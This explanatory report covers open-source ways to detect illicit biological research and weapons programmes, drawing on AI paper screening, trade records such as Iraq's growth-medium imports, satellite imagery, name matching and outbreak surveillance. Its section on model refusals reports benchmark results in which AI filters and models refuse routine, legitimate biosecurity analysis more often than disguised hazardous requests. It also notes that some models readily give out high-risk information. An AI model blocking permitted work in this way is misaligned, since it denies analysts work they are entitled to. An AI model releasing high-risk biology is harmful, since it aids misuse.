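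The nearest task with measured error rates is screening abstracts for medical reviews, where researchers have to find a few relevant studies among thousands. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that a system called otto-SR missed far fewer relevant studies than human reviewers did. Tran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for randomised trials among 6,377 diabetes papers, and it found all 210. Open models did much worse in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, which averaged results from 515 prompts, including many poor ones.

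The table below applies these error rates to the earlier example of 2,000,000 papers, of which 200 merit expert review. CSET's specificity is an estimate based on its other figures and assumes that the network screened the 159,227 candidates.

| Screener and original task | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant papers found, of 200 | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's network, gain- or loss-of-function papers (Schuerger and colleagues) | 80% | about 98% | 160 | 38,000 |
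| otto-SR, medical reviews (Cao and colleagues) | 96.7% | 97.9% | 193 | 42,000 |
| Human reviewers in the same comparison | 81.7% | 98.1% | 163 | 38,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, randomised trials (Tran and colleagues) | 100% | 85.9% | 200 | 282,000 |
| Llama and Mistral models, medical reviews (*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*) | 83.6% | 36.6% | 167 | 1,268,000 |

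These numbers are only a rough guide, because recognising a randomised trial is much easier than recognising dangerous research. Tran and colleagues call their task relatively simple. Newer models may well do better, but analysts would have to measure that on their own papers. Results vary even on similar tasks. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on five reviews and found sensitivities from 77% to 100% at the abstract stage.

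Sanghera and colleagues show that a model's precision on a test set can greatly overstate its precision on a full set of records. They first tried six models on 800 records, about a third of which were relevant, and the best precision was 93%. They then ran five of the models on all 119,695 records with abstracts, of which about 0.2% were relevant. Precision fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%, as expected when relevant records are so much rarer.

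The models cost very little to run. Tran and colleagues paid about $0.0005 an abstract, which would come to roughly $1,000 for two million. Checking the flags is much more expensive. At 30 minutes each, otto-SR's 42,000 false flags would take 21,000 hours to check, so it would be worth paying considerably more for a model that produced fewer of them.

### When a model refuses to assess a paper

AI companies train their models to decline dangerous biology requests, and many also run separate filters that block requests before the model responds. An analyst who asks whether a virus paper is dangerous may trigger the same safeguards as someone who wants to misuse it.

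*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which were fictional requests that concealed a biosecurity hazard. The team ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model open files and use tools.

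When the researchers simply asked for the work, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which seemed to react more to the wording of a request than to the biology. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

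The researchers also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable, which is closer to what an analyst would ask. In one combination with GPT-5.5, the filter still blocked 40% of routine tasks before the model could judge them, and the model wrongly rejected another 20%. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of red-team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the tasks. Reasoning about the biology may have helped a little, but the filters blocked so many requests that Wintermute and colleagues call this result preliminary.

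The main danger in a literature search is that the software silently records a blocked paper as harmless. Suppose a program would normally flag 95% of the 200 papers that merit review, but a filter blocks 40% of those 200. If the program treats blocked papers as harmless, it finds only 114, and its sensitivity falls to 57%. Sanghera and colleagues avoided this mistake by sending a record to the next stage whenever a model repeatedly failed to process it. In this search, that rule would give people about 20,000 more papers to read if the filter also blocked 1% of the harmless ones.

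A model's refusal to process a paper is not evidence that the paper is dangerous, because the filters blocked many routine tasks. Analysts should record refusals as a separate outcome and test models on papers labelled by experts before choosing one. Simple software can extract funders, grant numbers and approval statements without assessing risk.

Companies could also give verified analysts different access from the general public. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that could support such a policy. Its 542 prompts fall into three sets, from a very narrow group of high-risk topics to a broad range of beneficial biology, so a company can check whether it is restricting the high-risk topics without obstructing the beneficial ones. Some models in the paper freely gave out high-risk information, while others refused harmless questions.

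### Signs that research broke a rule

An analyst who suspects a breach first needs to know who paid for the work. Most US oversight of biological research applied only to federally funded work (Batalis, 2024, *Anticipating Biological Risk*). The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires anyone who holds, uses or transfers certain listed pathogens and toxins to register. An experiment that violates the funding conditions at one institution could therefore be within the rules at a private company.

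The most obvious warning sign in a paper is no mention of a required approval. US guidelines tied to National Institutes of Health funding require a local biosafety committee to review many genetic engineering experiments before they start. If a paper describes such an experiment and mentions no approval, the researchers may have skipped the review, or they may have obtained approval and left it out because the journal did not ask for it. The committee's records would show whether it approved the experiment.

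Another sign is a paper that does not state the laboratory's biosafety level, or gives one lower than the organism seems to need. Such papers are common, so this is weak evidence. CSET's experts could not confirm that researchers had used the appropriate containment in the 488 papers they examined. The main US biosafety manual is also guidance rather than regulation, and a weakened strain may need less containment than the natural one. A mismatch between records is more informative, such as a paper that names a high-containment laboratory missing from the country's treaty reports.

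It is even harder to establish that research went outside a grant's terms. A paper may credit a grant for studying how a virus spreads among bats but describe experiments that alter the virus. Public grant databases usually contain only a short summary of the project. The full proposal may include the experiments, the funder may have agreed to a change, or another grant listed in the paper may have paid for them. An analyst would need the award terms and progress reports to determine whether the work was allowed.

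The analyst also has to apply the rules in force when the researchers did the work. For example, a paper published in 2026 might report experiments finished in 2023, before a May 2025 White House order banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research.

The US definitions also depend on what researchers could reasonably have anticipated, whereas a paper mostly reports what happened. CSET points out that scientists often cannot predict whether a change will make a pathogen stronger or weaker, so a paper that reports a more harmful microbe may describe a result the researchers did not expect. Researchers may also have broken a rule by starting an experiment they expected to be dangerous, even if it failed. To distinguish these cases, an analyst needs the original proposal and evidence of what was known at the time. The paper alone can justify asking the institution or funder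 about the work, but it seldom justifies an accusation.

### What papers leave out

A government running a secret weapons programme has no reason to publish its results, though its scientists may publish related work that looks harmless. Companies also keep research private to protect their intellectual property. Batalis notes that work without federal funding is less regulated and less visible to the US government, so some of the laboratories with the least oversight are also the hardest to monitor through published papers.

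Coverage is uneven even for published work. CSET's map used English-language records, and Sharma and colleagues also looked only at English-language work. Some databases restrict who can use them. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations and conference papers. An analyst who finds fewer Chinese theses after that date may be seeing the effect of reduced access rather than a decline in research.

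Titles and abstracts leave out most of the detail. The containment used, the exact strain and the funding usually appear only in the full text, if at all. Researchers often deposit genetic data separately, which gives analysts another record to compare with the paper. Papers appear months or years after the experiments, and failed experiments may never appear anywhere.

### When scientists stop publishing

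The best-known case of learning from a gap in the literature comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. In early 1942 Flyorov visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no replies, and noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one.

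Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940, and by 1942 many were working on the bomb. He also had unusually good evidence, because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, many prominent people went silent at about the same time, and his own discovery should have attracted replies. But physicists were also leaving their usual research to work on radar and other military projects, which could also have explained the silence. The Soviet government did not have to rely on his inference, because its spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941.

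Most publication gaps in biology are much less striking. If a group publishes an average of two papers a year, at random times, it has about a 14% chance of publishing none in a given year (e⁻²). Among 1,000 such groups, about 135 would publish nothing that year by chance alone. For a group that averages ten papers a year, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Papers tend to cluster, for example at the end of a grant, so empty years are more common than this calculation suggests.

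Government policy can reduce publication across a whole field without anyone hiding research. From October 2014 until 2017, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Earlier in the decade, restrictions delayed the publication of research on H5N1 bird flu for a few months. The May 2025 order may also reduce publication, since Godbold and colleagues think uncertainty about the rules is probably making scientists hesitate to propose important research. An analyst who noticed American virologists publishing less in 2027 should consider the order's effects before suspecting a secret programme.

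A single institute's output may fall simply because someone retired or because the database treats its new English name as a different institution. Analysts can run the same checks as for the Arvenian institute whose output fell from 30 papers a year to 4. Continued purchases would make the drop in papers more suspicious, as they did for the Iraqi research centre in 1990, but a laboratory that had switched to making commercial vaccines would show much the same pattern.

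## Using trade records, satellite images and staff data to examine state programmes

A secret weapons programme can avoid publishing papers, but it still has to buy equipment, occupy buildings and employ people. Other organisations record these activities for their own reasons, such as collecting customs duty or filling a vacancy, and some of their records are public or for sale. The records are most useful for testing an existing claim, for example that a plant makes only vaccines or that a laboratory employs only ten people.

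### What each kind of record can show

National trade statistics give the total weight and value of a class of goods that crossed a border, usually over a year. One international class covers growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, but it also includes mixtures for plant, animal and human cells. Shipping records can name the sender and receiver, though many governments keep those names confidential. Data companies sell these records within weeks for some countries. Neither source covers goods made and sold inside one country. A sudden jump in imports often has an ordinary cause, such as a new vaccine factory or a distributor that supplies several neighbouring countries.

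Tenders, which invite companies to bid for a contract, can reveal a planned purchase months ahead, sometimes with floor plans and equipment lists. Defence ministries often keep sensitive contracts out of public tenders, and private companies seldom have to advertise theirs. The usual mistake is to treat a planned purchase as a completed one. In the late 1980s, for example, Iraq signed a contract for a 5,000-litre fermenter but could not get an export licence for it, according to weapons inspectors' October report, published as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

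Patents name inventors and owners and describe the invention in detail. Most patent offices publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so an analyst sees fairly old work. Companies keep some inventions as trade secrets, and governments can classify others. Many patents cover ideas nobody has ever used, so a patent is weak evidence that a site has a working process.

Company registers list directors, addresses and sometimes owners and accounts. The accounts may be published a year or more after the events they describe, and some registers omit the people who control a company. Shared addresses cause many false leads, because one accountant's office may be the official address of hundreds of unrelated firms.

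Job advertisements can show, before staff arrive, what skills and equipment a site expects to need. They disappear once the employer fills the post, so analysts depend on archived copies. A repeated advertisement can look like expansion when the employer can't find anyone to hire. The wording may also be uninformative. Smithson reports that most scientists who joined the Soviet weapons programme had accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, and learned the purpose of the work later, if at all.

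Author affiliations and conference lists link people to employers and colleagues. They lag behind events by months or years, leave out staff who never publish, and can mislead when a visiting researcher keeps an old address. In August 1988, two employees of Iraq's weapons programme attended a British conference on anthrax, hoping to meet scientists from Britain's biodefence institute. A delegate list would have given analysts two useful names, but attendance alone is weak evidence of weapons work because most people at such a conference want to control the disease.

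Commercial satellites photograph buildings, roads, fences and construction work, and a new image can be on sale within days. Archived images can show roughly when a building went up. Clouds can block the view, roofs hide what is inside, and providers sometimes restrict images of sensitive areas. Tight security is the feature most often mistaken for a sign of a weapons programme.

### Iraq's growth medium

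The best-known use of trade records to examine a biological weapons programme was in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons, and sent inspectors from a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check. Iraq said it had done only basic research, with ten people at one site.

The inspectors' April report, also published as a United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), compares Iraq's imports of growth medium with what its hospitals could have used. Iraq said its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year between 1987 and 1994. In 1988 alone, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, a government purchasing agency, imported nearly 39,000 kilograms, supposedly for hospital diagnosis, which was enough to last the hospitals about two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for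 only four or five years, in which time the hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kilograms, or under 3% of it.

The package sizes and types of medium didn't fit hospital use either. Diagnostic laboratories use tiny amounts and normally buy packages of a kilogram or less, because medium spoils quickly once opened. These imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms and did not include the types that hospitals used most. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but the inspectors had information that Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, and they found further large packages in the country. Throughout this time, the health ministry kept buying small packages through its own import office, including a few kilograms of two types months after the other agency had imported more than two tonnes of them.

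Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed it and the paperwork after the war. By this account, none of it had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had sent the affected hospitals replacements, though tonnes of the same medium remained in good condition. Iraq produced documents to show that the health ministry had received and distributed the medium, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

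Other accounts give slightly different totals. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, puts imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes and the amount missing at 20 tonnes. The larger total may include the later purchases.

The size of the discrepancy mattered. Smithson (2011), in *Annotation to Germ Gambits*, quotes political scientist Marie Chevrier's observation that, for nearly any biological agent, a range of quantities would fit both peaceful and hostile purposes. The same is true of growth medium. If Iraq had imported two or three times what its hospitals needed, a poor estimate of that need could have explained the difference, but no plausible error could explain a surplus of nearly 200 times.

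Even so, the missing medium showed only that Iraq could have grown a great deal of bacteria and had given a false explanation. The inspectors needed other evidence to connect the medium with weapons. They learned that the same purchasing agency had bought machines for filling containers, and Iraq acknowledged this only when they confronted it with evidence. A potential supplier confirmed that the agency had also tried to order dangerous strains of anthrax, though Iraq denied it.

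The inspectors also had doubts about a desert plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal-feed factory. Its design included costly safety features for work with infectious material, and no foreign contractor had ever visited. Iraq said the plant was to have been one of the largest of its kind in the world, but could not produce a single public announcement about it. Iraq had also falsified an end-user certificate, a document used to inform an exporting country who will use the goods, by naming a different site for a fermenter bound for Al Hakam.

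### Where the Iraqi evidence came from

Very little of this evidence was public when the inspectors used it. Iraq's declarations supplied the figures for hospital use, and the inspectors found the stored drums. Information on sales came from suppliers and governments. In December 1994 UNSCOM wrote to a few governments to ask about sales of biological materials to Iraq. JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* (1998), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Israel provided copies of documents on the sale of 10 tons of growth medium by Oxoid, a British company. Smithson puts Oxoid's 1988 sale at 40 tons, so the Israeli documents may have covered only part of that sale.

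The public learned of the discrepancy later. Wright (1995) reported in the Los Angeles Times that UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, had described the excess imports to a closed meeting on 27 February 1995. The full comparison appeared in the April report. That month, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1995), a British MP asked which Western companies had supplied the materials, and a minister replied that the government did not comment in detail on what UNSCOM told it about companies trading with Iraq.

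An analyst with only public trade statistics might have noticed a jump in exports of growth medium to Iraq in 1988. But the statistics would not have shown the size of the drums it came in, the agency that received them or how much medium the hospitals used, and these details ruled out the innocent explanations.

Iraq also had political reasons to talk. The June *Note by the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 1995) describes how Iraq refused to discuss biological weapons until it saw some prospect that the Security Council would lift sanctions. Meanwhile, other governments gave the inspectors more documents. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in a written declaration on 4 August.

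Three days later General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew its declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs (157 according to Smithson) and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August the inspectors obtained a large cache of documents. The trade evidence therefore helped produce the first admission, along with inspections and the hope of sanctions relief, but Iraq admitted filling weapons only after the defection.

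### Why biological sites are hard to recognise

The bombing of Iraq in 1991 was an unplanned test of how well outsiders could identify biological weapons sites. Smithson compares the targets with what inspectors later found. Analysts had looked for fences, guard towers, air defences and large air-handling systems. They correctly identified two sites, Salman Pak and Al Taji, but mistook two others for production plants. Coalition bombs also destroyed a baby-milk factory that had no part in the programme.

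Two important sites survived. Al Daura, a vaccine plant, had Iraq's only high-containment production facility but little visible security. Al Hakam was isolated and heavily guarded, and its layout was copied from Iraq's main chemical weapons complex. Analysts could have noticed the resemblance in photographs but did not identify the plant before the war. They may not recognise a useful clue in an image until someone has been inside a similar building.

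Inspectors' findings also contradicted US imagery analysts' interpretations after the war. The analysts objected at first, but their interpretations improved after Ekeus arranged for the two groups to study the photographs together.

Biological sites have few distinctive features because the important equipment fits inside ordinary buildings and has ordinary uses. In October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 sites in Iraq, of which five were known to have played a significant role in the weapons programme. The others included 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, which inspectors had to watch because their equipment could also have been used to grow dangerous bacteria.

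Nuclear programmes are often easier to detect than biological ones. A large reactor gives off heat and needs cooling, and work with nuclear material can leave traces in air and water. In the mid-1990s, nuclear inspectors in Iraq sampled water at sites from near the Turkish border to the far south. A state can hide a nuclear site, for instance by putting it underground. But uranium, unlike a pathogen, can't be grown from a small sample, so inspectors can compare how much nuclear material a country should have with how much they find.

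Bacteria multiply, so an inventory of them soon goes out of date. Cropper, Rath and colleagues (2023), in *A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that accounting for materials cannot by itself verify compliance with the treaty. They propose using open sources to check states' annual treaty reports and asking the relevant state about any contradiction. Iraq's growth medium was an exception to the difficulty of accounting for materials, because inspectors could weigh it.

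### The expansion of Sergiev Posad-6

Sergiev Posad-6, a military site outside Moscow, houses the 48th Central Scientific Institute. In Soviet times its scientists worked on smallpox, and on Ebola and other haemorrhagic fever viruses. In October 2024 The Washington Post published satellite images of major building work there. NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* summarises the newspaper's conclusion that the construction was consistent with a high-containment laboratory.

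Some parts of a high-containment laboratory are visible in satellite images. The Soviet programme's high-containment suites kept air pressure below that of the surroundings, filtered the air and sent waste for special treatment. This takes machinery, so analysts look for unusually large ventilation units, a separate waste-treatment building and a heavy power supply. None of these features is conclusive, because drug factories also need elaborate ventilation. Finding them together at a military institute with a history of work on dangerous viruses makes a high-containment laboratory much more likely.

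Russian officials were open about the site's connection with dangerous pathogens. Its commander, Sergey Borisevich, called it the "backbone of the country's biological defense system" and said it would develop medical protection against biological weapons for troops and the population. NTI argues that this contradicts Russia's repeated official statement that it has "nothing new to declare".

Whether a new defensive laboratory would contradict Russia's statement depends on what question Russia was answering. Smithson mentions the statement alongside Russia's failure to document that it had eliminated or converted the Soviet programme. If the question was about past activities, a new laboratory would not necessarily change the answer. To establish a contradiction, an analyst would need the relevant form and the entries for laboratories and defensive research in the same report.

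Images can show when the buildings went up, how large they are and what equipment stands outside, but not which organisms the staff handle, what experiments they do or even whether the laboratories are working. As NTI points out, a laboratory that studies a deadly pathogen may look identical to one that tries to turn it into a weapon. The images are therefore strong evidence of construction and fairly good evidence of high containment, but they barely change the odds that the purpose is offensive.

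The United States had already accused Russia in 2023 of maintaining an offensive programme, so that judgement did not depend on the newspaper's analysis. In a 2025 assessment, which Smithson cites, the US government said that Russia was "extensively modernizing" facilities inherited from the Soviet programme, including Sergiev Posad-6. This supports the report of building work but doesn't establish its purpose either. Russia has never let outsiders into its defence ministry's core biological sites. Equipment tenders, job advertisements and papers by the institute's staff could narrow down the purpose, though a military laboratory may publish few of them.

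### Matching names with AI

Before combining records, analysts have to work out which ones refer to the same person, company or place. This step, called entity matching, is difficult even in well-documented cases. The UN inspectors wrote "Fudaliyah" for an Iraqi production site that Smithson calls "Al Fudhalliyah", and the general they called Hussein Kamel is Hussein Kamal in Smithson's account. Places also change names. The military site in Sverdlovsk that leaked anthrax in 1979 is now called Yekaterinburg-19.

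A matching program typically converts names into one alphabet, removes words such as "Limited", and scores how similar the results are. A language model can add likely translations, abbreviations and former names. The program then compares other details, such as registration numbers, addresses and directors.

Matching companies by similar names alone produces many false matches. Suppose analysts compare the names of 50 laboratories with a register of 2 million companies, which makes 100 million pairs. If the program wrongly matches only one pair in a million, it will produce about 100 false matches. Even if it finds one correct match for every laboratory, two-thirds of its matches will be wrong. A shared registration number is much better evidence than a shared name, so analysts should use one to confirm a match before adding up a company's purchases.

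The same technique can link companies to each other through shared directors, owners or telephone numbers. A chain of links becomes less reliable as it grows. If each of four links has a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 66% (0.9⁴).

### Detecting change and classifying goods

Change-detection software aligns two images of the same place and marks the differences. This lets a small team watch hundreds of sites and look closely only at those that seem to have changed. Shadows, snow and seasonal changes in vegetation cause false alarms, and a person still has to work out what a new building is for. Smithson expects AI to help imagery analysts but recommends that they also consult former inspectors, who know how a site's appearance from above compares with what is on the ground.

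Classifying goods means deciding which customs code or export-control entry applies to a product. This is hard because control lists contain technical limits, conditions and exceptions. Smith and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, publicly available chatbots frequently misclassified goods when given the law, the lists and a product description. They classed some harmless goods as controlled and missed some controlled ones. Newer models may do better, but an exporter or licensing authority would need to test them on its own products.

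Only a few governments had announced that their export-control authorities were adopting AI. Smith and colleagues describe some working systems and several ideas that nobody had yet put into practice:

| Task | Status in March 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking buyers and sellers against sanctions lists, aliases and company registers | Some commercial tools use AI | A similar name may belong to someone else |
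| Making a first classification of goods | South Korea has a system in use for nuclear items | It was not designed for biological goods |
| Answering general questions about export rules | Australia and the United States have public assistants | Australia warns that its assistant may give wrong answers |
| Asking researchers questions to identify controlled items | Some companies and research institutes are developing tools | Compliance staff still decide difficult cases |
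| Comparing licence applications with past misclassifications and forged documents | Proposal | Authorities may lack permission to train a model on old applications |
| Checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention | Concept only | No institution has the authority to assess the results |

The working systems help exporters and officials follow export rules. None searches public records for secret biological programmes, though their methods for checking buyers and sellers could help an analyst do so. Licensing authorities hold applications and end-user certificates that outsiders can't see, so an outside analyst using the same software would have less information.

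Kathleen Vogel, in an essay for Centrum Balticum, suggests that AI could combine scientific papers and satellite images with purchasing, financial, energy, waste and patent records to look for signs of illicit research. But Vogel also warns that AI relies on recorded information, is poorly suited to judging tacit knowledge, and has limited ability to infer a government's motives.

### A false lead in Arvenia

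Suppose analysts are examining Tellin Biologics, a state-owned vaccine plant in Arvenia. They want to know whether its purchases in 2025 fit its stated production of human vaccines.

Satellite images show that a second production hall appeared at the plant between March and November 2024. A 2023 tender was for fermenters to expand vaccine production, and in early 2025 the plant advertised 40 jobs, mostly in packaging and quality control. These records fit the official explanation, though a plant with another purpose might have similar records.

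The analysts then estimate from the company's accounts that it needs about 1,200 kilograms of growth medium a year. According to their matching program, which searches commercial shipping records, the plant received 9,600 kilograms in 2025, eight times the estimate. The gap looks like a small version of the Iraqi discrepancy.

An analyst checks each recipient. Tellin Biologics received 900 kilograms under its current name and 600 under a former name, which the company register confirms. The other 8,100 kilograms went to Tellin Trading, a separate company with a different registration number, owners and directors. The program had merged the two because their names looked almost identical in the Latin alphabet and both gave an address in the same business park. Tellin Trading's website and customer list show that it supplies dairies with materials for testing milk.

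The plant therefore received 1,500 kilograms, and the 300 it did not need could easily be a reserve. If the analysts had required an exact match, they would have avoided the false lead but also missed the 600 kilograms delivered under the old name. They had to match loosely first and then check every large result.

The new hall does not appear in Arvenia's latest treaty report, which was due in April 2025 and covered 2024. The job advertisements suggest that production began later, so the analysts make a note to check the next report. They also record why they rejected the match with Tellin Trading, so that the program doesn't produce the same lead again next year.

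## Reading disease reports and public genetic data for unusual events

A laboratory accident or an attack may first become public when people fall ill, as happened after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Health agencies already search news and social media for signs of outbreaks. This is called event-based surveillance, as opposed to routine surveillance, which counts the cases that doctors and laboratories report. Analysts looking for illicit biological activity can use the same systems, and can also search public archives of genetic data, which sometimes contain traces of unpublished work.

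### From a news story to an alert

The process starts with software that collects reports. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system led by the World Health Organization (WHO), draws on around 15,000 public sources, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*. EIOS sorts articles into more than 600 categories, such as diseases and public health measures, and identifies the places they mention.

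A system can find reports only in the languages it searches. In March 2024 EPIWATCH, an Australian system, recorded 112 outbreak reports from Nigeria after its developers added terms in Nigerian Pidgin. The March median for earlier years was 27, according to *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria*. The comparison covers a single month, so more disease or more news coverage may explain part of the rise.

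One outbreak can produce dozens of articles, which the system or its staff must group together. *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022* (Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues, 2025) treated articles as describing one outbreak if they reported similar numbers of people with the same symptoms in the same place less than 30 days apart. This reduced 1,404 articles to 310 outbreaks. A looser or stricter rule would change that total by merging separate outbreaks or counting some twice.

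People then decide what to report. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. The officer on duty looks for events that could seriously affect public health, are unexpected, might spread across borders, might lead to travel or trade restrictions, or are getting a lot of attention in the German media. The officer checks each event against official sources and presents it to colleagues, who decide together whether to report it. In about six months of 2023, the team reported 223 signals, 27 of which reached the weekly teleconference of German health authorities.

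### ProMED, EIOS and EPIWATCH

ProMED, launched in 1994, depends most on people. Its 30 expert moderators in 24 countries scan media reports and other sources and add their own commentary. Specialists review each report in stages before publishing or rejecting it, according to *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* On 30 December 2019, ProMED alerted its subscribers to undiagnosed pneumonia in Wuhan, using a health authority notice that was circulating on Chinese social media.

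ProMED moved to a new platform in April 2025 and began charging for subscriptions. In *31 Years Strong and Still Growing*, ProMED's parent body, the International Society for Infectious Diseases, says it had exhausted every other way to fund the service. As of May 2025, a free account gave access to five full posts a month, which is too few for systematic monitoring.

EIOS collects far more material and leaves most of the judgement to its users. WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* says that 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using it by the end of 2025. Version 2.0 came out that autumn with AI features, new data sources and a multilingual interface, according to the system's newsletter (EIOS, 2025). In October 2026, WHO set a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance (WHO, 2026).

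EPIWATCH, which the University of New South Wales launched in 2016, falls between the two. It searches Google News for more than 4,000 terms and also searches a set of chosen sources, according to *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*. Software ranks and processes the reports, and staff then review and enter them by hand, as described in *Using open-source intelligence to identify early signals of COVID-19 in Indonesia*. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance* reports that EPIWATCH has since added language models and a tool for assessing the origins of epidemics. Researchers also used it to look for illness around an illegal laboratory in Las Vegas, but Honeyman, Moa and colleagues could not establish a causal link (*From Reedley to Las Vegas*).

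A newer service, BEACON, uses AI to sift reports, suggest a threat level and draft a summary, which experts then edit. It is based at Boston University, which launched it in 2025.

### How much the systems find, and how soon

A Dutch early-warning committee published 178 foreign disease threats in 2013 and early 2014. ProMED reported 121 of them (68%), and a daily report from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control covered 79%, according to *ECDC Round Table Report and ProMed-mail most useful international information sources* (Bijkerk, Monnier and colleagues, 2017).

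Martín-Sánchez and colleagues tested EIOS over two weeks in July 2023, when the German team reported 20 signals. The team's usual 56 sources produced 1,138 articles, which contained 15 of the 20 signals. An evaluator also screened more than 1,000 sources, which produced 35,546 articles and contained 16. Signals typically appeared half a day earlier in the larger set, but precision fell from 13.2 signals per 1,000 articles to 0.5. The four signals missing from both sets came from restricted official channels.

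These sensitivities, 75% and 80%, are probably overestimates. The list of 20 signals includes only those the team found and considered relevant, so it omits any outbreak that everyone missed. The team also found that only 35 of its 56 sources were still active that December. An analyst who relies on a fixed list of sources could conclude that a region has had no unusual events when the website covering it is no longer active.

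South Korea's disease control agency used EIOS to find 425 events in 99,945 articles between June and October 2023, according to *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The agency found eight of them an average of 20 days before WHO listed them. That average excludes the other 417 events, so users should not usually expect a 20-day lead.

Some of the evidence for EPIWATCH's speed comes from case studies. In August 2022 it picked up reports of three patients with severe pneumonia in Tucumán, Argentina, about a week before the provincial health ministry notified WHO of the cluster. The cause was *Legionella*, a bacterium that often spreads through water systems. Honeyman and colleagues selected this example because EPIWATCH was early, so it doesn't show how often EPIWATCH is early.

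Results also vary with the disease. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* compared seven systems, including ProMED, on outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu. Individual systems found 38% to 72% of the events, and together they found 93%, on average ten days before official international reports. By contrast, *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* found that EIOS and another system, HealthMap, detected only 22 of 238 influenza outbreaks (9.2%) in 24 countries within two weeks of onset. Journalists are more likely to cover a few cases of bird flu than the start of an ordinary flu season. A deliberate outbreak that looked like a common illness could also get little early coverage.

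### What language models have been tested on

Most of the tests cover one step of the process, such as extracting facts from a report that someone has already identified as important. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) had three open models each extract the disease, country, date, and numbers of cases and deaths from WHO's Disease Outbreak News, a collection of more than 3,000 reports since 1996. The system recorded the majority answer, so if two models read 15 cases and one read 17, it recorded 15.

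Voting among the three models removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but it doesn't help when an ambiguous sentence misleads all three. Two of the models were built on the same base model. WHO's reports are also much tidier than local news, and most describe outbreaks that officials already know about. Good results on them would therefore not show that the models can detect outbreaks early.

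Classifying cases is harder than extracting numbers. In *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 Thinking 70 invented hospital cases and asked it to apply official US definitions of infection. With a standard prompt, it got 15 of the 70 wrong (78.6% accuracy). More careful prompts improved its accuracy. The cases contained complete, well-organised clinical data, which news reports almost never do.

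Parekh and colleagues came closer to testing detection in a 2024 paper. They trained language models to recognise mentions of infections, symptoms and similar events in social media posts about COVID-19, then applied the models to posts about other diseases. A sharp rise in these mentions would have given warning of mpox four to nine weeks before WHO declared an emergency. But the researchers already knew an mpox epidemic had occurred. To estimate how often the method raises false alarms, they would need to run it over long periods without an epidemic.

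An unnamed early-warning system cited in *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* had a sensitivity of 83.3% and a precision of 76.9%, and it detected outbreaks a median of 9.3 days before official confirmation. The article warns against assuming that such results will hold elsewhere. The percentages would also fit a test of only 12 outbreaks, in which the system found 10 and raised three false alarms.

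Developers are now trying to automate more of the work. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that would gather and analyse several kinds of evidence before issuing a warning. EIOS has also added AI, but its launch announcement gives no error rates. Until users have error rates, they should keep the original article beside any AI summary and check a sample of the reports the software discards.

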